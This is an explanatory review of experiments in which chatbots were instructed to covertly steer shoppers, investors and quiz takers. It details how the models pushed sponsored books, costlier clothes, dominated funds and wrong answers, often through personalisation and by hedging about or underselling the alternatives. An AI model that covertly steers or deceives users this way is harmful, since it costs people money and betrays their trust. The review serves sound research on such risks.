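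The researchers then told participants that the experiment was about steering, showed them which books had been sponsored, and repeated the offer. The keep rate fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points in the placement chat. It fell by 1.2 points on the search page, which could have been due to chance. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after talking to the persuading chatbot, 26 now took the dollar, while 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. The keep rate for that chatbot was then 32.4%, close to the search page's 31.8%.

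Salvi and colleagues attribute the fall to resentment at being manipulated. Some people may also have changed their answer because the explanation implied that they should. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

People enjoyed both the placement chat and the persuading chatbot more than the search page, rating the experience at about 4.2 out of 5 with each chatbot and 3.8 with search. But they were no more confident that their book was a good fit, and no more likely to expect to read it within a month.

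### Who noticed

Only 22.3% of people who had used the persuading chatbot said they had noticed any bias in its recommendations, and some of those reports were false alarms. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored about as often as chance would predict. When users of the persuading chatbot reported bias, 80% of the products they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues used a stricter score that gave a zero to everyone who had noticed nothing. It averaged 17.9% for open persuasion, 9.5% for covert persuasion and about 3% for the search page.

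When the persuasion was covert, the sponsor lost about half of the gain in selections, but people reported bias hardly more often than in the placement chat. An operator worried about losing customers' trust might accept the smaller gain. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe research on chatbots trained to work personalised product ads into their replies, and likewise conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

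In the labelled condition, 60% of people said they had noticed no bias, although the researchers had warned them and labelled the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Others may not have regarded openly labelled promotion as bias. The average detection score of 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that the other two thirds were unaware that some books were sponsored.

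### Reversing the instruction

In January 2024, before any of the five models in the eBook experiment existed, Werner and colleagues ran what they call a proof of concept. They asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to talk to an assistant based on GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels with similar ratings and prices, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants had ten minutes and typically sent about eight messages. They had a reason to ask about the books' contents because they could win money for answering questions about them. Their final choice was hypothetical.

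The system prompt favoured *Norwegian Wood* for half of the participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the other half. It told the assistant to stress the strengths of the favoured book and gently point out the weaknesses of the other, without lying. About 70% of participants chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant favoured it, compared with about 35% when the assistant favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. Reversing the instruction changed about 36% of choices. Participants also found the favoured book 19% more attractive.

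The 36% and the 38.8 points in the eBook experiment are similar in size but measure different things. Salvi and colleagues compared persuasion to almost no promotion, while Werner and colleagues compared persuasion in opposite directions. Werner and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because they assumed its result would fall in the middle. If it did, steering in either direction moved only about 18 people in 100. But the neutral result could lie closer to one end, for example if *Norwegian Wood* were easier to sell.

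Only 39% of participants did not notice the steering, although the paper's title includes the phrase "without detection". Steering also worked on people who noticed it. Among them, 67% chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant favoured it and 37% when it favoured the other book. The gap was wider among those who did not notice, at 76% and 31%, but the evidence that they were easier to steer is weak (*p* = 0.09). People who notice steering may also differ in other ways, such as how closely they read.

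The experiment made steering easier to spot than the eBook study did. Participants compared only two books, and they could earn a bonus for correctly saying whether the assistant had tried to influence them and in which direction. Werner and colleagues also told everyone at the start that the assistant worked for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering succeeded despite this general disclosure. Because everyone received the disclosure, the experiment can't show how much stronger the steering would have been without it.

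### What the assistants said

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales tactics into eleven types and had three language models check every book description for each type. They counted a tactic only if all three models found it. On a small test sample, the results largely agreed with those of two human readers.

With open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Links to the reader's stated tastes were more common by 65 points, and appeals to a book's popularity by 33. The chatbots also made claims about critics or readers that the catalogue neither supported nor contradicted, such as that critics consider a book a must-read. These claims were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were rare, with a difference of 3 points between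 sponsored and other books.

The assistants also described the alternatives less favorably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book, such as that some readers found it slow, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat description that offered no reason to read it. They wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books. A chatbot selling vacuum cleaners could do the same with a warm paragraph about the sponsored model and only "a cordless vacuum with a washable filter" for its rival. Both descriptions might be true, and a shopper who saw only the rival's would find nothing wrong with it.

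Hedging about the alternatives had the strongest link with success. The selection rate was about 21 points higher when the model hedged about every other book but never about the sponsored one than when it treated all books alike, with the other measured tactics held constant. The figure was 19 points for underselling the alternatives and 12 for personalisation. Praise showed no link, but nearly every sponsored book received it, leaving too few conversations without it to compare. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots gained more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book, but this is therefore less certain than it appears from these figures.

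These results are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not control which tactics the chatbots used. Suppose a reader asks for a hopeful novel about meeting aliens, and the sponsored book is the only hopeful one among the five. The chatbot can truthfully warn that the others are bleak, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. The analysis would then attribute the sale to the hedging rather than to the good match. A better test would randomly instruct some assistants to hedge about the alternatives and others not to.

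The covert chatbot comes closest to such a test, because its instructions reduced several tactics at once. The difference in how often it undersold other books shrank from 42 points to 8, and the difference in personalisation shrank from 65 to 33. Differences in the eleven tactics statistically account for 57% of its lower selection rate, but the analysis can't clearly separate the effects of individual tactics. When the researchers added measures of style, such as the length of descriptions, no single tactic or style measure remained statistically significant.

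A conversation published by Werner and colleagues shows how personalisation can work against a stated preference. The participant liked fantasy and crime novels best, which favoured the magical *Kafka on the Shore*, but the assistant was selling the realistic *Norwegian Wood*. It admitted that a fantasy reader might prefer the other book, then said that trying unfamiliar genres was exciting. When the participant agreed, it cited their "adventurous spirit" as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*. The participant later mistook *Kafka on the Shore* for part of a series, which would have counted in its favour. The assistant corrected the mistake and added that *Norwegian Wood* had a clearer resolution. The participant chose *Norwegian Wood* and thanked the assistant.

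Another participant preferred character-driven stories to magical ones, and the assistant recommended *Norwegian Wood* for that reason. An honest bookseller would probably have recommended it too. Language models used to rate the conversations detected personalised suggestions in 97% of them, including both this good match and the conversation with the reader who had asked for fantasy. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting tactics unless someone also judges which book suited the reader.

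Some commercial chatbots already give advice in a personal voice. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, checked 1,536 answers to real shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. A stated preference is not evidence of sponsorship, and the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. But a company could promote a product through ChatGPT without changing the chatbot's tone much.

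### Spending real money on clothes

Price hardly mattered to people choosing products in the eBook and novel experiments. By contrast, Zac and Gal gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

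People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget, though this estimate is rough because each group had only around 66 people. Part of the increase came from using a chatbot at all, since people also spent more with the ordinary chatbots, which had no instruction to sell anything. The effect of steering is the difference between the customised ChatGPT and the ordinary one, which must be smaller than the full increase over search.

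Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to show best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. They attribute the rest to the customised assistant's wording, which was slightly more positive and emotional. It asked one person who wanted a black T-shirt "why not invest just a bit more" and suggested that a better shirt might save money in the long run. The experiment did not vary brands and wording separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

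The more expensive clothes had no better Amazon ratings than the ones people bought through search, and Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality. But ratings measure quality only roughly. Buyers probably judge a T-shirt partly by its price, so an €8 shirt and a €13 shirt can both get 4.4 stars even if the second lasts longer. The study found no sign that people got more for their money, but it can't rule out differences in fabric or fit that ratings don't reflect.

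Chatbot users reported lower trust and found the task harder than search users did, but they spent more. An assistant may therefore influence a purchase even if the shopper doesn't trust it much. It can do this by changing which shirts the shopper sees, since even someone who distrusts the advice has to choose from those.

Other research also suggests that an interface can raise spending without a hidden instruction. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies of voice assistants. Shoppers were more likely to choose an expensive upgrade over a basic option when they used a voice assistant than when they shopped on a screen or by text. This suggests that speech itself has an effect, so the result may not apply to chatbots that people type to.

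### Where the experiments agree and differ

In all three experiments, a few plain-language instructions were enough to change what people chose or spent, and no team needed to train a special model. Werner and colleagues got a clear effect from a model that is now several generations old. Noticing the steering or distrusting the assistant did not reliably protect people.

The eBook and clothing experiments had different results for chatbots that had not been told to persuade. In the eBook experiment, replacing the search page with a chat that used neutral descriptions made no reliable difference to the selection rate. In the clothing experiment, ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending. This is probably because of the products on offer. Salvi and colleagues connected the search page and the chatbots to the same catalogue and used the same method to find matches, whereas the chatbots in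 the clothing experiment brought up different brands from those that Amazon's search favoured. The choice of products a chatbot retrieves can therefore matter a good deal, even if the chat format may do little by itself.

People's opinions of the assistants also differed. They liked the eBook chatbots better than search but trusted the clothing chatbots less. In the eBook experiment, the books appeared inside the chat, participants could choose one with a single click, and nobody had to consider the price. The clothing task involved a real shop and money that participants could otherwise keep, so they had more reason to doubt the advice. These explanations are guesses because no experiment has varied the stakes while keeping the assistant the same.

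Participants in all three experiments had to choose a product, so the results show that assistants can change which product people choose, but not that they can get more people to buy. The clothing experiment also shows that assistants can steer people to a more expensive product, which would raise a shop's revenue even if the number of buyers stayed the same.

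## Experiments with an objectively worse option, and comparisons with human sellers

The eBook experiment showed that a chatbot can persuade people to choose a randomly selected book, but it could not show whether this harmed them, because someone who ends up with a different novel may enjoy it more. To measure harm, researchers need products they can rank without knowing the buyer's tastes. They can get these by including a dominated option, which pays less than an alternative whatever happens.

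Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which one option was objectively worse than another. Such options also exist in real markets. For example, several funds may track the same share index but charge different fees. Greubel and colleagues also cite research on life insurance in India, where agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others available.

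### Two funds that track one index

The experiment ran on Prolific in April and May 2026. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how many units to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

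Investors then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. For an investor who pays in *x* units per period, the funds end up worth:

- Fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*
- Fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

*G* is the final value of one unit invested in every period. It depends on luck but is the same for both funds, so it cannot change which pays more. The funds pay the same when *x* is about 66.7. Fund A always pays more below that amount, and Fund B above it.

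| Paid in per period | Fund A, as a multiple of *G* | Fund B, as a multiple of *G* | Better fund | Loss from choosing the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A | 3.3% |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B | 2.2% |

These losses are small. *G* averages about 11, so the wrong fund costs an investor about 4 pence at 45 units and 6 pence at 100. At the minimum payment of 15 units, the worse fund returns 26% less, but that is still less than 9 pence. So investors had little reason to spend long on the decision. Real savers have more at stake, since an extra fee of half a percentage point a year takes about 14% of a lump sum over 30 years.

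The better fund is not obvious, but an investor can find it with simple arithmetic, by expressing the charge per payment as a percentage of the payment and adding the other fee. At 45 units, the total is 13.4% for Fund A and 16.3% for Fund B.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its system prompt named one of the funds, chosen at random, and told the model to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards it without revealing this aim. The prompt contained no sales arguments and limited each answer to three short sentences. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time. When it recommended the worse fund to investors, it was therefore almost always following its instructions rather than making a mistake.

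### How far the advice moved choices

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the same share for investors who had an adviser.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
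| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it lowered the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points, so at least 46% of the people who would have chosen well on their own must have switched. When it promoted the better fund, it corrected at least 65% of the choices that would otherwise have been wrong. The model was the same in both cases, and its instructions differed only in the name of the fund.

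Theories that assume rational buyers who can see the payoffs cannot fully explain these results, but investors in the experiment saw only the fees. They had to work out the payoffs themselves, which many could not or did not do. The experiment shows that people accept a worse product on a chatbot's advice when comparing the products takes effort. They might resist the advice if the screen showed the two final values side by side.

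Bad advice made investors only slightly less satisfied. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers averaged 3.55 across both funds. A company that relied on customer ratings could easily miss bad advice.

### Investors the promoted fund suited, and those it did not

Most investors without an adviser chose Fund B, including 87.7% of those who had invested enough for it to be the better fund and 71.9% of those who had not. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may look for the lowest management fee, a common rule of thumb for choosing funds. This rule leads to the better fund for large investments and the worse one for small investments, so the large investors' good results do not prove that they understood the problem better.

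These figures also help distinguish informing from persuading, because information should mainly sway the people a product suits. Among small investors, whom Fund A suited, 28.1% chose it without advice. That share rose to 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 85.6% when the bank's chatbot did. Among large investors, whom the fund did not suit, the share rose from 12.3% to about 52% with either chatbot. The chatbots were therefore only somewhat more persuasive when their advice was right, raising the share by 46 to 58 percentage points, compared with about 40 when it was wrong.

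People who invested more also tended to score higher on financial literacy and to be more willing to take risks. If anything, this makes the result for large investors more worrying. Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone can protect people from biased advice.

### The bank's disclosed interest

In the bank version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it.

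Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure of payment to weaken the chatbot's influence, but they found no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose well was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points, so the disclosure could have removed anywhere from none to three tenths of the harm.

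Prior wariness is an unlikely explanation, since wary investors would not have followed the neutral chatbot to a worse fund in such numbers. More probably, the disclosure did not make people wary enough to check the fees themselves. It was also vague, and nobody told investors that the bank earned money on whichever fund its chatbot recommended, though an alert investor could guess this.

Besides learning about the bonus, investors in the bank version learned that the chatbot came from a bank, which may have made it seem more expert. If the bank's name raised trust while the bonus lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Separating them would require an experiment with a bank chatbot that had no stake in the choice.

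### Chatbots against paid people

The 600 lay advisers in the fund experiment were Prolific participants who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. As with the bank's chatbot, investors knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice. The bank's chatbot was more effective than the lay advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one.

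Lay advisers are a poor substitute for a sales force, so Greubel and colleagues added an exploratory group of 200 people who reported working as financial advisers. This group advised only 200 investors, so the estimates are rough. When promoting the better fund, the professionals did about as well as the lay advisers. The two chatbots combined did 6.4 points better than the professionals, but the evidence for that lead is weak (*p* < 0.10). When promoting the worse fund, the professionals were about 10 points more effective than the lay advisers, which brought them within 4 points of the chatbots. Their gap with the chatbots was not statistically significant.

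The researchers also tested the different kinds of adviser on different days, rather than randomly assigning investors to them. The groups differed in age and region of origin, for example, although adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The researchers did randomize which fund each adviser promoted, so the evidence that advisers steered people is stronger than the evidence that chatbots were better at it.

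In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest were randomly assigned to chat with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

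People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a paid human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human, so Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy about twice as much.

The advantage was smaller in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3. Quiz takers gave the answer the model argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for the human persuaders in the first experiment, and the difference was not significant. DeepSeek was no better than people at arguing for right answers, but it was significantly better at arguing for wrong ones (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own.

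Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. Regular customers might likewise learn to discount a sales agent that gives bad advice, but only if they can recognise bad advice. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can catch a false claim about it, but the fund investors had no such knowledge and made only one choice.

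More skilled human persuaders have also lost to AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems persuaded people more reliably even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The paper's stated implications concern political communication, and arguing about issues differs from selling because debaters don't need to know the stock or find out what a customer wants.

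Findings in the wider literature are less uniform. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found AI messages at least as persuasive as human ones while others found the opposite, and attributes much of the variation to context. None of the experiments described here compared an AI with an experienced shop assistant selling consumer goods. All of them took place in text, whereas a good salesperson in a showroom can watch the customer's face and hand over the product.

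### Harmful choices without a dominated option

Few consumer products are strictly worse than their rivals, so a more common danger is a product that does not fit the buyer's needs or budget. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 233 people in China and on Prolific. About half of them played shoppers on a fixed budget and consulted a chatbot to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop.

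Each of these choices had one suitable option and three harmful ones. One harmful option looked like a scam, with a low price, few reviews and pre-orders only. Another had unnecessary features and cost more than the budget. The last was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. These options are worse for the shopper described, but the researchers ranked them by judgement rather than arithmetic.

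Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with a version of GPT-4o. One version tried to help the shopper. Another had a hidden aim. Its system prompt awarded it 100 points for moving the shopper to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the suitable one. A third had the same aim and a list of eleven manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and invented evidence.

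| Change after the conversation (purchases) | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to the suitable option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The abstract gives the rate of harmful shifts in the helpful chatbot group as 35.8%, but the detailed results give 28.3%. The group's outcomes add up to 100% only with the 28.3% figure.

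The 33-point difference in harmful shifts overstates the damage from the hidden aim, because it is measured against a chatbot that was trying to help. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided without a chatbot. They also counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, so some of these people had already chosen a harmful option. The purchases were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by choosing badly. In the other half of the study, people chose how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. The results were similar, with harmful shifts in 12.8% of cases for the helpful chatbot and about 42% for each of the others.

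The list of tactics did not significantly change people's choices. But each of these two purchase groups had only 38 people, so the true effect could be more than 10 points in either direction. The tactics may have made the chatbot's motive easier to notice. In written comments about the purchases, 28.9% of people who had talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the aim. This difference could be due to chance. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful.

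Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a much larger study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safer fund and a riskier one. The choice involves a real trade-off, so moving someone from one fund to the other is not necessarily harmful. Both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. They also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen, but did not significantly increase requests to speak to a professional adviser.

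The health task was closer to ordinary shopping. Participants chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. The chatbot with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The other chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already held. Neither chatbot significantly increased the share of people who paid for a trial.

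That null result matters because these participants, unlike those in the shopping experiments, could decline to buy anything. But it does not rule out that chatbots can create purchases. The cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so a conversation had less to add. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards may have contributed.

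As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, a chatbot given a goal could often influence people without special tactics. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in conversations about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally successful. People's views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear and guilt, and more in those with attacks on other groups. These are correlations, and a chatbot may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who only counts manipulative phrases could misjudge how much a sales agent influences its customers.

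Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British and American shoppers may not hold elsewhere.

### Why the chatbots did better than people

Chatbots write more than human persuaders, and they write faster. In the quiz, Claude's messages averaged about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, experts who had practised against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This is the best evidence that the amount of information matters, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly.

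Length explains less of the persuasion in the fund experiment. The chatbot had to keep its answers short, investors sent it about as many messages as they sent human advisers, and longer advice was not more successful. Longer advice may not have helped because the choice depended on only two fees, which left few other facts to add. An AI sales agent's ability to provide a lot of information probably helps it more when it sells laptops than when it sells one of two nearly identical funds.

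The quality of the advisers' arguments is harder to measure. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify the arguments and found that chatbots mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations and human advisers in 80.5%. Neither the kinds of argument nor measures of style, such as how analytical the language was, explained the chatbots' lead. The researchers then had the model rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and human advisers 4.73, and controlling for this score reduced the chatbots' lead from 12.2 points to a statistically insignificant 2.2. When the analysis also included the measures of style, the lead was 6.3 points.

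This suggests that the chatbots made a better case, but GPT-5 mini was rating advice it had written itself, and a model may rate its own style more highly. Ratings from an Anthropic model were similar, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 mini was simply favouring its own writing, although language models may share biases that people don't have. The score also doesn't show what made the advice persuasive. Liu and colleagues found one possible explanation, the use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". Claude used them more often than people did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. But DeepSeek used them even more than Claude and was less persuasive, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

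The chatbots' consistency probably contributes as well. The human advisers' language varied more, and some of them may have been confused, bored or slow to type. A consistent chatbot can outperform the average person without outperforming the best. The professional advisers' results fit this explanation, but AI has also beaten champion debaters, so it can outperform selected experts too.

Some people may also have been reluctant to mislead a stranger for £2.50. That would help explain why the chatbots' advantage was larger for bad advice than for good advice in both the fund experiment and the quiz. Neither team tested this explanation, and the difference could also arise because most people already choose well when the advice is good, so a better persuader has less room to change the result. If reluctance does play a part, a company that replaces its sales staff with an AI would remove a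 restraint that now protects some customers.

The remaining possible explanation is trust in machines. Investors in the fund experiment knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person, so some may have followed the chatbot because they considered it more expert or objective. Claude also did better than people with quiz takers, who did not know for certain which they were talking to, but its long messages may have revealed that it was a chatbot. Greubel and colleagues propose giving people identical advice under different labels to separate trust in the adviser from the quality of the advice.

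## Experiments on when people follow, discount or refuse a machine's advice

Psychologists gave people identical advice under different labels well before shops used chatbots. They worked with algorithms, meaning any fixed procedure for calculating an answer, from a simple average to a statistical model. In some experiments people avoided an algorithm that was more accurate than they were, and in others they followed an algorithm more readily than a person. Differences in the experiments' designs explain much of this apparent conflict and help predict when shoppers will defer to an AI sales agent.

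### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

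The researchers randomly varied what people did before this choice. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off they were. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions and their errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

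This reaction cost them money because the model was better. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and almost twice as large in a task that asked them to rank US states by number of air passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the admissions model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

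High expectations may partly explain why people avoid a model after seeing it make errors. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation. Among people who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, those who had seen its errors chose it less often than those who had not (55% compared with 63%). Participants also believed that people learn from their mistakes better than a model does, so they may have seen the model's errors as permanent.

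### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

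The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

When people guessed someone's weight and then received advice, they moved their guess an average of 45% of the way towards the advice if it was labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% if it was labelled as other people's. For a first guess of 143 pounds and advice of 163, those averages would give final guesses of 152 and 149. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart position of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When people could choose their adviser for the weight task, 75% picked the algorithm over another participant.

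Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than an algorithm's, but participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight.

In the weight task, participants who followed the advice more closely became more accurate, because the advice was close to the man's actual weight of 164 pounds. But they could not know that the advice was good, so the algorithm label would presumably have made them follow bad advice more closely too. Participants discounted the algorithm's advice less than advice from people, but they still moved less than halfway from their own guess toward it.

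### Why both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues reused the air passenger task with 403 people, none of whom saw any predictions before choosing. 88% let the algorithm determine their bonus when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when the alternative was their own. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, too, people who had not yet seen the model's errors either preferred it or had no clear preference. People tend to be willing to follow an algorithm at first, but less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and they often abandon it after seeing it fail. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude lost influence after arguing against right answers that people were sure of, while human persuaders did not, which suggests that people also lose trust in language models after seeing them make errors.

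A shopper who knows nothing about vacuum cleaners will compare the AI agent's advice with a stranger's review or a shop assistant's opinion, and that comparison favours the AI. Someone who has owned three cordless models will be harder to persuade because they will compare the advice with their own experience.

Shoppers can notice errors such as a wrong price or an out-of-stock product. They are much less likely to notice that an assistant recommended a mediocre product over a better one, because they usually don't try the product they didn't buy. Logg and colleagues make the same point about choosing employees or dating partners, where nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Algorithm aversion could therefore make shoppers abandon an honest assistant that makes visible mistakes but keep trusting a fluent one that steers them toward worse products.

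### Matters of fact and matters of taste

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports six experiments, with over 56,000 participants, on how the kind of task affects trust in algorithms. In one, people saw ads for advice from either an algorithm or a human. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the ad for a human's advice and 0.5% on the ad for an algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal.

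Dating and finance differ in many ways, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants predicted the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the intuitive one. The gap disappeared among people who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. People who have asked a chatbot for a poem have seen similar abilities, so the gap may be smaller now than in 2019.

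These results seem to contradict the finding that people gave an algorithm more weight even on romantic attraction. One possible reason is that clicking on an advertisement shows whether people seek advice, whereas weight on advice measures how much they use advice they have already received. The attraction task also asked for ratings from 1 to 100, which may have made it seem more mathematical. If people avoid asking machines about taste but use the answer once they see it, a shop can increase an assistant's influence by having it answer ordinary searches by default.

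Shoppers make a similar distinction between products. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) summarises experiments with over 3,000 people. More participants chose the products an AI had recommended when told to consider only practical qualities, while more preferred human recommendations when told to consider only pleasure. In another experiment, people ate one of two identical chocolate cakes. They rated the cake as less tasty but healthier if they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had selected the ingredients.

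The same person can value both function and experience in one product. When participants imagined buying a winter coat, they preferred an AI's help more strongly the more they cared about practical features such as breathability, and a person's help more strongly the more they cared about how the coat felt. Longoni and Cian attribute this pattern to a widespread belief that machines are good at assessing function and bad at assessing experience, and stress that the belief is not necessarily true. According to the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (2022), the effect weakened when participants did an exercise in considering the opposite view.

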